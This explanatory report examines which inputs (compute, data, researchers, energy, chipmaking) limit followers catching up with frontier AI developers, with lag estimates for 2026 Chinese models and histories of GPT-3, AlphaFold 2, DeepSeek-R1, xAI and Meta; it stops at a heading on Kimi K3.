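# Which inputs limit catching up in frontier AI: software, data, computing power, energy or chipmaking

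## What goes into a frontier AI model, and what counts as catching up?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. Most recent frontier models come from a few American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Followers are developers whose best model is less capable. They include Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), and Western ones such as Mistral in France. People usually express the gap as a lag, which is how long ago the frontier reached the follower's current level. For the closest followers, the lag is a matter of months.

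This is surprising, because companies with much smaller budgets might be expected to lag by years. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and OpenAI outspent them by even more, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from the research group Epoch AI. Whether followers can close the remaining gap depends on what goes into a model and which of those inputs they can get.

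### The chain of inputs

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) identifies three drivers of progress in frontier AI: computing power (compute), data, and algorithms, the methods that turn compute into a capable model. It reports that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year and training datasets about 2.5 times a year, while better methods have made the use of compute two to six times more efficient each year.

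Researchers devise methods and test them, mostly by running experiments on chips. Data comes from the public web, from people who write and label examples, and increasingly from other AI models. Compute comes from specialised chips, which have the longest supply chain of the three inputs. A firm such as Nvidia designs the chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, using lithography machines from ASML in the Netherlands to print the circuits. Samsung, Micron and a few others supply high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data quickly.

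The chips then go into data centres, whose electricity use is measured in gigawatts (a large nuclear reactor produces about one). Epoch AI reports that OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity in 2025 and that the company forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for 2027. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times what it spent in 2025.

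Every input costs money, and most of the money goes on compute rather than staff, even at small companies. Epoch AI analysed the accounts that MiniMax and Z.ai published for their stock market listings in January 2026. In the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax spent $314 million, including $180 million on compute and $48 million on staff. Z.ai spent $312 million in half a year, including $192 million on compute and $72 million on staff. Their revenues over those periods were $53 million and $27 million, so investors covered most of the spending. The sums are much larger at the frontier. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026 and about $895 billion of spending commitments, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, a report on the company's stock market filing.

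### Training a model, and running it

Developers make a model in stages that draw on different inputs. In the first stage, pretraining, the model works through an enormous body of text and learns to predict what comes next. After each bad prediction, the training software adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the model. These strengths are called weights, and a finished model is essentially a very large file of them. Pretraining occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months.

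Fine-tuning continues training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. This teaches a model that could only continue a text to do a particular job. It takes less compute than the earlier training but considerably more human labour, though AI-generated examples now replace some of that labour.

In reinforcement learning, the model tries tasks and receives a reward for success. The method suits work where software can check the result, such as mathematics or programming. Developers have used it to train models that reason step by step before answering. To do the same, a follower needs many checkable tasks and enough chips to run the model through them repeatedly.

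The training run that produces the released model accounts for a small part of development costs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. They put the share at 22.6% of $141 million for MiniMax and 12.3% of $216 million for Z.ai. The rest paid for experiments at various sizes, generating training data, and models that were never released.

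Running the trained model for users, called inference, also uses compute for every answer, so its cost grows with use. Epoch AI estimates that from August to December 2025, when GPT-5 was OpenAI's leading model, the company took in about $6 billion and spent about $4 billion on inference for paying and free users, plus about $1 billion on staff. Anthropic appears to have spent a smaller share of its revenue on serving customers in the first half of 2026, $2.38 billion out of $16.29 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Its total compute bill was $8.95 billion, and most of the remainder paid for training, research and internal use.

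The same chips can serve customers or run experiments, so a company short of chips has to choose. Even Anthropic told investors that demand exceeded its compute. Inference also affects how capable a model is. Bengio and colleagues attribute a good part of recent improvement to letting models compute for longer before they answer. So a follower could have a good model and still be unable to run it at its best for many people.

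### What copies cheaply and what does not

Some inputs can serve any number of users at once. Weights are a file, so anyone with a copy has the whole model, and the company that made it still has its own copy. Methods can be shared in a paper or a conversation, and datasets can be copied onto disks. By contrast, only one company can train on a chip at a time, and each additional chip requires more silicon, memory and factory capacity. Factories and power stations take years to build. Researchers fall in between, since they work for one employer at a time but take what they know to the next.

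A spillover is knowledge that competitors gain without paying to discover it, and it can spread quickly. Epoch AI reports that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Within months of OpenAI releasing o1, its first reasoning model, several other developers had their own, some trained with several times less compute.

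Being able to copy a method easily does not make it easy to catch up, though. The follower still has to train a model with the method, which Epoch AI supposes might take three months, and the leader keeps working during those months. Leaders can also copy followers by reading their papers and downloading their open models (models whose weights anyone may take). If both sides adopt the same method, a tenfold difference in compute remains tenfold. A copied input narrows the gap only where it helps the follower more than the leader.

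On OpenAI's 2024 figures, a follower that learned from the leaders exactly what works and skipped every experiment would need only about a tenth of the research compute, which is also about the size of the spending gap. This is the best case for copying, and real followers are far from it. MiniMax and Z.ai, like OpenAI, spent most of their research compute on something other than final runs. Denain and Wu looked for a milder effect, in which a company that skips some exploration should put a larger share of its research compute into final runs. MiniMax's share fits that prediction, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's. Data from three companies, with wide margins of error, cannot settle whether the effect exists.

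### Substitutes, complements and the binding input

Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other, and complements if each is of little use without the other. An imaginary laboratory has ten researchers and 400 chips. Each researcher can design and supervise one experiment a week, and each experiment needs 100 chips for that week. The laboratory can therefore run only four experiments a week, which leaves six researchers with nothing to test. Chips and researchers are complements here, because an eleventh researcher would add nothing without more chips, while another 100 chips would allow a fifth experiment.

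If the idle researchers find a way to get the same answer from an experiment half the size, the laboratory can run eight experiments a week on the same 400 chips, and researchers' time has substituted for hardware. How far this can go depends on whether small experiments predict the results of large ones, which they sometimes fail to do.

The binding input is the one where a small increase would shorten the lag most. In the example, chips are binding at first. With 1,500 chips and experiments back at their original size, researchers would be binding, because ten people can supervise only ten experiments. So an input can be indispensable without being binding. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper about competition with China, says that Chinese developers have excellent researchers, plenty of data and abundant cheap energy but lack chips and capital. Anthropic competes with those developers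 and campaigns for limits on their chip supply, so it has an interest in this diagnosis. If the diagnosis is right, another power station would barely shorten a Chinese developer's lag today, even though every data centre needs power.

It is an open question whether researchers and research compute are substitutes in practice. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to try to estimate the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which a company raises its compute per employee when employees become one percent more expensive relative to compute. The two are substitutes if the elasticity is above one and complements if it is below one.

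The result depended on how they measured compute. When they counted raw operations, they estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. Compute had become far cheaper relative to wages, and the companies had bought much more of it per employee. When they instead counted the number of experiments near the size of a frontier model, they estimated −0.10, which is not statistically different from zero and makes the two almost perfect complements. Frontier models had grown so fast that one such experiment became more expensive relative to a salary, yet the companies still shifted their spending towards compute.

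Both estimates rest on only 27 observations, and one of the main inputs is a guess. Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI's research compute cost a third as much as its training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. Denain and Wu later estimated that OpenAI's final training runs that year cost about a tenth of its research spending, which is almost the opposite, although the two papers may draw the line between training and research differently. A wrong ratio would not affect the estimates if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed over the decade, both could be off, the second one badly.

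### Four things people mean by catching up

The binding input also depends on the goal, and debates about catching up run at least four goals together.

The easiest kind of catching up is reaching a level that the frontier passed long ago. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe an "access effect": as chips and methods improve, the cost of any fixed level of performance falls, and more people can afford it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took at least $4.6 million of cloud computing to train, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match it for a tenth of that. This kind of catching up requires no new inventions. It is limited by a modest budget or a few competent engineers, and the budget needed falls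 over time. If someone has published the weights of a model at the desired level, downloading them may be enough.

Holding a steady lag is harder, because a follower that wants to stay six months behind has to advance as fast as the leaders do. Pilz and colleagues pair the access effect with a "performance effect", in which the improvement that lets a small developer reach last year's frontier also lets a large one go beyond this year's. If the leaders' compute grows fivefold a year, a follower that keeps a tenth as much may keep pace, but one that slips to a twentieth will probably fall further behind unless spillovers or better methods make up the difference. So for this goal, growth in the chip supply and continued access to whatever the leaders make available matter more than the size of that supply.

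Drawing level means closing the gap entirely, and the help from spillovers dries up on the way. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economist's model of a pause in AI development, writes the follower's monthly progress as a sum of two terms:

progress = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

In Gan's model, a follower's own research grows with its compute and the quality of its models. The follower also gains from diffusion, the knowledge that leaks from the leader. Gan sets the diffusion rate δ at about 0.106, so leaked knowledge closes roughly a tenth of the remaining gap each month, and this help shrinks in proportion to the gap. Gan's illustration assumes that a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch a leader who has stopped altogether, a figure borrowed from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It follows from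 this assumption that diffusion provides 81% of the follower's initial progress. Neither number is a measurement of China or any other follower. If the same follower had the leader's compute, it would catch up in 4.4 months. Close to the frontier, a follower's progress comes mostly from its own research, which compute drives in this model.

A follower that has overtaken the leader has nothing left to copy, so Gan's diffusion term is zero. Distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, cannot help either because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, it needs a stronger model that already exists. Epoch AI considers three routes for developers with little compute: inventing methods faster, copying methods, and training on rivals' outputs. Only the first can put them in front. The limiting input might then be unusually good researchers, and DeepSeek's memory-saving designs are evidence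 that a follower can have them. It might equally be compute for experiments. Epoch AI leans towards compute, noting that the Transformer-based language model, the scaling laws that relate compute to performance, and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google.

Whether a follower has caught up also depends on the measure. If the leader's model gets 99.9% of some set of tasks right and the follower's gets 99%, their scores are less than a point apart, but the follower makes ten times as many mistakes. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, prove that on any measure with a ceiling, a developer whose compute grows slowly eventually converges with one whose compute grows exponentially faster. Without a ceiling, the gap generally persists, closing only if the measure rises more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is very slow. In their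 example, a software engineer who checks an AI agent's work every few hours and wants each piece to be correct will eventually see little difference between the expensive model and the cheap one. An engineer who wants the agent to handle ever longer projects alone will keep seeing a difference.

A follower with an equally good model may still not have caught up in the sense a government cares about. *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), a commentary from the American policy research organisation RAND, argues that a country with much less total compute than a rival can match its individual models but still be unable to deploy them as widely, try as many approaches or support as many competing developers.

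### The dispute

One view is that compute matters most for catching up. Anthropic calls better algorithms "both a function and a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it", reasoning that developers find them through experiments and that more chips allow more experiments. The think tank CSIS proposes in *Securing the AGI Laurel* that compute be the main measure of competition between the United States and China. Epoch AI, which does not sell models, reaches a similar but weaker conclusion, that distillation may reduce the compute a follower needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold.

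The other side holds that cheap copying and rising efficiency erode a compute lead. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that returns to compute diminish so strongly that even companies able to scale exponentially faster than the rest will end up with little advantage in capability. All three also co-wrote the 2026 paper with Fogelson, which limits that conclusion to certain kinds of measure.

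## How far behind are the followers?

Estimates of the lag differ widely, sometimes for the same model. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, put the model at least four months behind and guessed six. Much of the disagreement comes from which tests people choose and how they convert the scores into months.

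### From test scores to months

A capability index combines a model's results on many tests, or benchmarks, into a single number. The simplest kind is a weighted average. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, publishes an Intelligence Index in which office work, coding, science and general ability each count for a quarter. The company chooses the tests and the weights, so changing either one changes every model's score.

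The other kind estimates how hard each test is from the results themselves, using item response theory, a technique that psychologists developed for exams. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a simple version:

p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the probability that a model solves a task, θ is the model's capability and δ is the task's difficulty. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and gives one half when capability equals difficulty. Software then estimates the capabilities and difficulties that best fit the observed successes and failures. CAISI reports capability on a scale where each extra 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. In its April 2026 tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 had about fourteen times DeepSeek's odds of solving any given task.

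Epoch AI's Capabilities Index works similarly but also estimates how sharply each benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. GPT-5 scores 150 on it. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024.

The last step is to find the date when the frontier had the follower's score. New models arrive weeks or months apart, so there is rarely an exact match. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) describes three ways to estimate the lag. Counting from the next frontier model above the follower slightly understates the lag, and counting from the next one below slightly overstates it. The third way is to fit a trend line to each side's best models and measure the time between the lines.

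Kimi K3's preliminary score on Epoch AI's index was 155.5, between those of GPT-5.3 Codex (5 February 2026) and GPT-5.4 Pro (5 March). This put it 4.4 months behind by the first method, 5.3 by the second and 6.1 by the trend lines. The 90% confidence interval for its score ran from 153.9 to 158.2. On Epoch AI's scores from that spring, the bottom of the interval was close to Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, and the top was level with GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. So the uncertainty in this one score allows a lag of between about three and nearly eight months.

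### Looking backward and looking forward

A lag is a backward-looking gap, the time since the leaders were at the follower's current level. The forward-looking gap is a forecast of how long the follower will need to reach today's frontier. The two are equal if both sides advance at the same speed, and the forward-looking gap is longer if the leaders are faster.

Scaling01 estimated that the Chinese developers' lag in July 2026 was about twice as long. Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview in April and offered it only to selected organisations. Its score on Epoch AI's scale was about 161, which scaling01 converted from Anthropic's own index. The Chinese trend line reaches 161 in March 2027, 11 months after the announcement, with a 90% range of 8.7 to 14.4 months. This assumes that the trend continues, but it is based on only a handful of models, and the next release could change it.

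If OpenAI released a far better model tomorrow, Kimi K3's backward gap would not jump, because the frontier would still have passed Kimi K3's level on the same date. The gap does grow by a day for every day that no follower releases a better model.

The backward figure works as a forecast only if the followers keep pace with the leaders over the months ahead, but people often use it without that condition. In December 2026, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* put the best Chinese models level with American models from six and a half months earlier. It then told readers to expect whatever worries them in American AI today to come from China about six months later.

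### What the main measurements found

Epoch AI reports that every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Open models, most of the best of which are Chinese, have been closer since January 2026, averaging four months, or 8 index points, behind the best closed models. The frontier usually rises 14 points a year, so 8 points would take nearly seven months at that rate, but it moves in jumps. Gemini 3 Pro raised it by about three points in November 2025, so a model that scored 151 the next spring was only five months behind.

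Western followers also trail the frontier. In April 2026, Meta's Muse Spark reached a level on Epoch AI's scores that Anthropic and OpenAI had reached two months earlier. Mistral Medium 3, released in May 2025, was about eight months behind the frontier, though its score had a very wide margin of error.

The US government's estimate for spring 2026 was longer. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields and put it about eight months behind, roughly level with GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results had put the model level with American models only two months old. CAISI is part of a government that restricts chip sales to China, so it has an interest in the result. But it chose its benchmarks before seeing any results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly.

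Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. In hacking tasks it matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of only four months.

By contrast, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) calls the gap between American and Chinese models "effectively closed", with the best American model 2.7% ahead in March 2026. The 2.7% figure comes from Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into Elo ratings, like those used in chess.

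A percentage of an Elo rating means little, because the scale has no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, the percentage gap would shrink even though the models hadn't changed. At a rating of about 1,500, a 2.7% lead is about 40 points, which on the standard Elo formula means that users prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. This is a small advantage in pleasing users, and converting it into months requires knowing how fast the frontier's rating rises. It is also a poor measure of the gap on hard tasks, since two models can answer an everyday question equally well and differ greatly on a difficult one.

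Bloomberg's research arm also reports the gap as a percentage, using scores from the LiveBench benchmark. According to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), the gap averaged 10% to 15% over the previous year, then fell to 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, gave about 3% in October.

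### Why the estimates disagree

**Saturated tests.** Scores bunch together near a test's ceiling. On CAISI's three mathematics benchmarks, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% and GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100%. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hacking puzzles, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 32% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%. An average over many saturated tests therefore shows a smaller gap than an average over hard tests. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped the science test GPQA Diamond from its index in September for this reason.

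**Tuning to benchmarks.** Developers can train specifically for well-known tests. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, a newsletter article from August 2026, calls this standard practice at many AI companies, which buy training data for the benchmarks where they are behind. Z.ai has an extra motive because it is a listed company and its index scores affect its share price. Testers respond by keeping some tests private, and these now make up 60% of Artificial Analysis' index.

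CAISI's results show how hard it is to tell tuning for public benchmarks from a real weakness. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74% on a public programming benchmark, SWE-Bench Verified, but only 44% on PortBench, a private one. Claude Opus 4.6 fell much less, from 79% to 60%, which suggests that DeepSeek tuned its model for the public test. But GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, fell from 73% to 41%. Probably OpenAI also tunes its small models and PortBench is harder in ways that expose weaker models, but the published scores aren't enough to determine how much each contributes.

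**Changed test mixes.** In October 2026, Moonshot's newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 55 points on the Intelligence Index and ranked fourth, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis replaced several of the index's tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell to 46, and the gap between the best open model and the leader grew from 3 points to 12, though the models had not changed. The new mix may well be better, since it has more private and difficult tests, but the difference between an August score and a November score does not measure progress.

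Kimi K3 was ahead in some skills and far behind in others. It beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in Arena's votes on building web pages, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, found that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, against 28.5 for the best American models. When asked to exploit 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, it never gained the ability to run its own code, the most serious outcome. The best American models did so for 20 flaws on average.

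An index combines such skills into one score, and the estimated lag varies between indexes. scaling01 calculated that Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, which at that time gave 58% of its weight to agent tasks and fairly short coding problems. On Epoch AI's index, it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. A follower can also win a private test. Kimi K3.1 Pro outscored Google's Gemini 4 Carbon by 1,678 to 1,609 on a private test of long office projects, although it trailed by 13 points overall, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

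**Unreleased models.** Most estimates of the lag measure the time between public releases, but American companies often use their best models internally first. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview, or an earlier version of it, six weeks before the announcement. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to Epoch AI's seven-month estimate for this reason, arguing that Chinese companies tend to release quickly. The two months are a personal estimate that nobody outside the companies can check. The measured lag also depends on which public date is used. Gemini 4 Carbon topped the Artificial Analysis index in October while only selected users had access, and a follower may announce an open model well before anyone can download it.

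### The trend during 2026

The table gives lags in months for successive Chinese models. The Kimi K3.1 Pro figure comes from EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), which used a new Artificial Analysis index designed to track progress over time. The GLM-5.3 figure is Epoch AI's, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*.

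| Model | Released in 2026 | Lag in months | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April | 8 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | June | 6 | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | July | 4.4 to 5.3 | scaling01, on Epoch AI's index |
| GLM-5.3 | August | 6 to 7 | Epoch AI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October | 3 | EconoTimes, on Artificial Analysis' progress index |

The gap probably narrowed until the summer. CAISI's two estimates, made with nearly the same method, fell from eight months to six, and Bloomberg's percentages fell over the same period. The UK's AI Security Institute also found a narrowing over a longer period, from six to ten months at the start of 2025 to four to seven for open models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

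In the autumn the gap seems to have widened again, at least in points. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 12 points behind the leader when Artificial Analysis introduced the new mix of tests in its index. A month later, on the same version of the index, it was 18 points behind, with 47 points against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Tom's Hardware suggests the lag could reach nine months, but that is a forecast of the effect of new American restrictions.

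The best Chinese models are behind. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, says evaluations have shown this consistently over the past year. Most careful estimates for 2026 put the gap at four to eight months. It is much less certain whether the gap is growing or shrinking, because the changes in the table are about as large as the uncertainty in a single model's score, and testers used different methods. The apparent widening in autumn is based on one month of one index, during which Anthropic released a new flagship model and Moonshot did not.

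## How have AI developers caught up so far?

Since 2020, followers have taken four months to two years to match particular frontier models. They copied different things each time, and different shortages slowed them down.

### GPT-3, 2020 to 2022

OpenAI described GPT-3's design and training in a paper in May 2020 but did not release the model's weights, so other developers had to train their own models using the published description. The best record of how they did so is Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 study in which Ben Cottier reconstructed the cost, staffing and timing of nine models.

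DeepMind was the first to catch up with OpenAI's GPT-3. Its model Gopher, which outperformed GPT-3, finished training in December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. DeepMind already had the chips and engineers and had begun scaling up language models before GPT-3 appeared. Cottier estimates that it then held back its own paper for nine months, which made the lag look much longer to outsiders. Google, whose AI labs were separate from DeepMind at the time, took about 18 months to catch up. Cottier thinks both had the means but lacked the conviction that a much larger language model would be worth the money until OpenAI showed that it was. Cottier estimates that without OpenAI's papers, it would have taken another six months for anyone else to discover this, with a range of one to 18 months.

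Meta was the first to set out to replicate GPT-3 and succeed. It released OPT-175B, with the same 175 billion parameters (weights), in May 2022, 23 months after the original. The project was far cheaper than OpenAI's:

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| All compute, including experiments | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
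| Duration | 92 days | 78 days |

Cottier estimates that GPT-3's final training run cost between $5 million and $33 million, and that Meta spent less on a similar model two years later. Much of the saving came from newer Nvidia chips, which were up to six times as efficient as the ones OpenAI had used. Free software for training across thousands of chips also helped. Meta could easily have paid GPT-3's full price in 2020, so cost probably doesn't explain its delay.

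Cost did matter for smaller groups. EleutherAI, a volunteer collective, tried to replicate GPT-3 on chips lent by the cloud company CoreWeave, with two people doing most of the work. The 20-billion-parameter model it finished in January 2022 used about 30% of GPT-3's training compute and performed worse than the original. Cottier is 85% confident that every publicly known model of GPT-3's class in those two years came from an AI company with more than $10 million in capital, working alone or with a university or a state.

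Cottier also estimated that with about $10 million for compute, a team would have room for mistakes and might need only four people with two years' combined experience of training large models. With $2 million, it would need its own hardware and would have to succeed almost on the first attempt, which only the top three to seven AI labs could do. Total compute for a typical project cost about 16 times as much as salaries and 31 times as much as collecting GPT-3's raw text. Cottier therefore ranks compute as the main obstacle, followed by expertise, with data and ideas far behind. Ideas were a small obstacle largely because OpenAI had published them.

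### AlphaFold 2, 2020 to 2021

In the second case, the leader at first shared only an outline of its method. In late 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won CASP, a contest in which programs predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, but DeepMind did not publish the full method until July 2021. By then David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington had built its own version, RoseTTAFold, and it published its paper on the same day as DeepMind's.

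According to Epoch AI, the laboratory knew the broad plan, which was for a single network to take in the sequences of related proteins, compare them using attention (a mechanism that lets every part of the input influence every other), and produce the structure directly. The laboratory did not know DeepMind's detailed architecture, its formulas for scoring errors during training, or its other training techniques.

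RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on the contest's proteins, on a measure of how closely the predicted shape matches the real one, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. It trained for four weeks on 64 chips. Epoch AI estimates that this took 1.4×10²¹ operations, about half of the 3×10²¹ it estimates for AlphaFold 2. Nobody has shown how much of the ten-point gap more compute would have closed. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's method was more efficient, in which case its unpublished details were the input that limited RoseTTAFold.

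A university could compete because the work needed relatively little compute. Training AlphaFold 2 took about a hundredth of the operations used to train GPT-3. Baker's laboratory also had decades of experience with proteins, so it was a specialist catching up in its own field.

### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1, 2024 to 2025

OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024 and disclosed even less than DeepMind had. It said it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason at length, and that results improved with more of this training and with more time to think. It published no recipe and hid the model's raw reasoning from users.

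DeepSeek released R1 a little over four months after OpenAI released a preview of o1. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 scored 79.8% on a set of competition mathematics problems, against 79.2% for o1, and 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, against 75.7% for o1. DeepSeek developed its own training method, which mostly rewarded the model for answers that software could check, and published the method along with the model's weights.

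Epoch AI estimates that training took 4×10²⁴ operations for DeepSeek's R1 and 4×10²⁵, ten times as many, for OpenAI's o1. It calls the o1 figure a "speculative guesstimate" because the estimate assumes that OpenAI built o1 on its earlier model GPT-4o and used little compute for the reasoning stage. The gap would be more than tenfold if OpenAI used a lot of compute for that stage, and less than tenfold if OpenAI started from a smaller model.

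Other developers may have picked up the basic idea sooner than R1's release suggests. Epoch AI has heard that Anthropic reproduced a reasoning model within about two weeks of o1's announcement. This is hearsay, but it is plausible because Anthropic already had the chips, the staff and a strong base model. But OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so the four months between that announcement and R1's release understate its lead. OpenAI also alleged that DeepSeek had trained on answers from OpenAI's models.

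DeepSeek's success surprised investors more than specialists. Nvidia had the largest one-day loss in market value in US stock market history, but Stanford HAI notes that analysts had been following DeepSeek and that AI scientists already knew some of its methods.

#### What the $5.6 million left out

Much of the shock came from the $5.576 million training cost in DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model from which it made R1. DeepSeek had used 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips for a total of 2.788 million chip-hours and valued each hour at $2, a typical rental price.

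So the figure is an estimate of what it would cost to rent the chips for one training run. It leaves out the price of buying the chips, salaries, data and the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1, which DeepSeek later said cost only $294,000. According to DeepSeek's report, it also leaves out earlier research and experiments. These are usually the largest cost. Epoch AI has estimated the share of research compute that final training runs took at MiniMax, Z.ai and OpenAI. If DeepSeek's share was in the same range, the research compute behind V3 cost between $25 million and $58 million. DeepSeek may well have been more or less frugal than the others, so this range only gives a sense of scale.

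A fairer comparison for the $5.6 million is the roughly $480 million that OpenAI spent on final runs in 2024, by the same estimates, rather than the $5 billion research bill that people used. Those OpenAI runs also produced several models. DeepSeek still spent far less, but the difference was much smaller than a thousandfold.

#### After R1

DeepSeek had trouble serving the users it had won. In July 2025 the Indian newspaper Mint described slowdowns, usage limits and dropped connections at Chinese AI companies, and repeated a report that DeepSeek had delayed its next model to avoid such problems. The US government had stopped sales of Nvidia's H20, the chip Chinese companies preferred for inference, in April. Mint concluded that the best-funded Chinese developers could still train at a scale comparable to Western ones and that the bottleneck was running the models afterwards.

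DeepSeek then fell further behind. US government testers later found that its models trailed American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*). They estimated that its next flagship, V4, was about eight months behind in April 2026. R1 had appeared when reasoning models were new and every developer was at an early stage of improving them. Epoch AI points out that reasoning boosted efficiency much more than most innovations do, so a fast follower had an unusual chance to gain a lot in a few months.

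### Two rich followers: xAI and Meta

DeepSeek had good methods but few chips. Two American companies trying to catch up could afford as many chips as they could get, but their results were very different.

Elon Musk launched xAI in July 2023, more than seven years after OpenAI's founding, with a small team from OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and elsewhere. The team brought much of the know-how and drew more from published research. But xAI lacked a place to train models, so it converted a disused factory in Memphis into a data centre called Colossus. Nvidia said in October 2024 that the first 100,000 chips had been installed within 122 days and that xAI was doubling the number.

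Grok 3 followed in February 2025. xAI said it had trained the model with ten times as much compute as Grok 2, and the model reached the top of Arena's user rankings. Grok 4 briefly led Artificial Analysis' index that July. In two years, xAI had gone from nothing to roughly level with the leaders, at least on those measures. It seems to have used more compute than they did to get there, since Epoch AI suspects that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were inefficient for their size.

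Meta started from a better position. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in January 2024 that by the end of the year the company would have computing power equal to almost 600,000 H100 chips, several times what Colossus had when it opened. Meta used some of this for its social networks and advertising. It had also replicated GPT-3, and its Llama models were the best-known open models in the West.

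Llama 4, released in April 2025, was a disappointment. Meta had submitted a version tuned for conversation to Arena, where it came second, but the downloadable version ranked far lower. Meta never released Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, and Epoch AI cites reports that the company discussed dropping it for a closed model. Meta had trained smaller Llama 4 models alongside a much larger one that was still in training, a method Epoch AI calls codistillation, so the smaller models depended on how well the larger one turned out.

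Chips can't have been what held Meta back, since xAI did better with fewer. Meta more likely fell short in research: choosing the right methods, testing them properly and getting a large organisation to act on the results. Its response also suggests this. In June 2025 it put $14.3 billion into the data company Scale AI, hired its founder to run a new laboratory, and offered researchers from rival companies very high pay. Ten months later, its Muse Spark model was only two months behind the frontier on Epoch AI's scores. Meta was also buying more chips during those months, so it's unclear how much the new staff contributed to the recovery.

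Both companies have kept scaling. According to scaling01, Meta and SpaceX AI, xAI's successor, are each working on models with about 10 trillion parameters.

### Kimi K3, 2026

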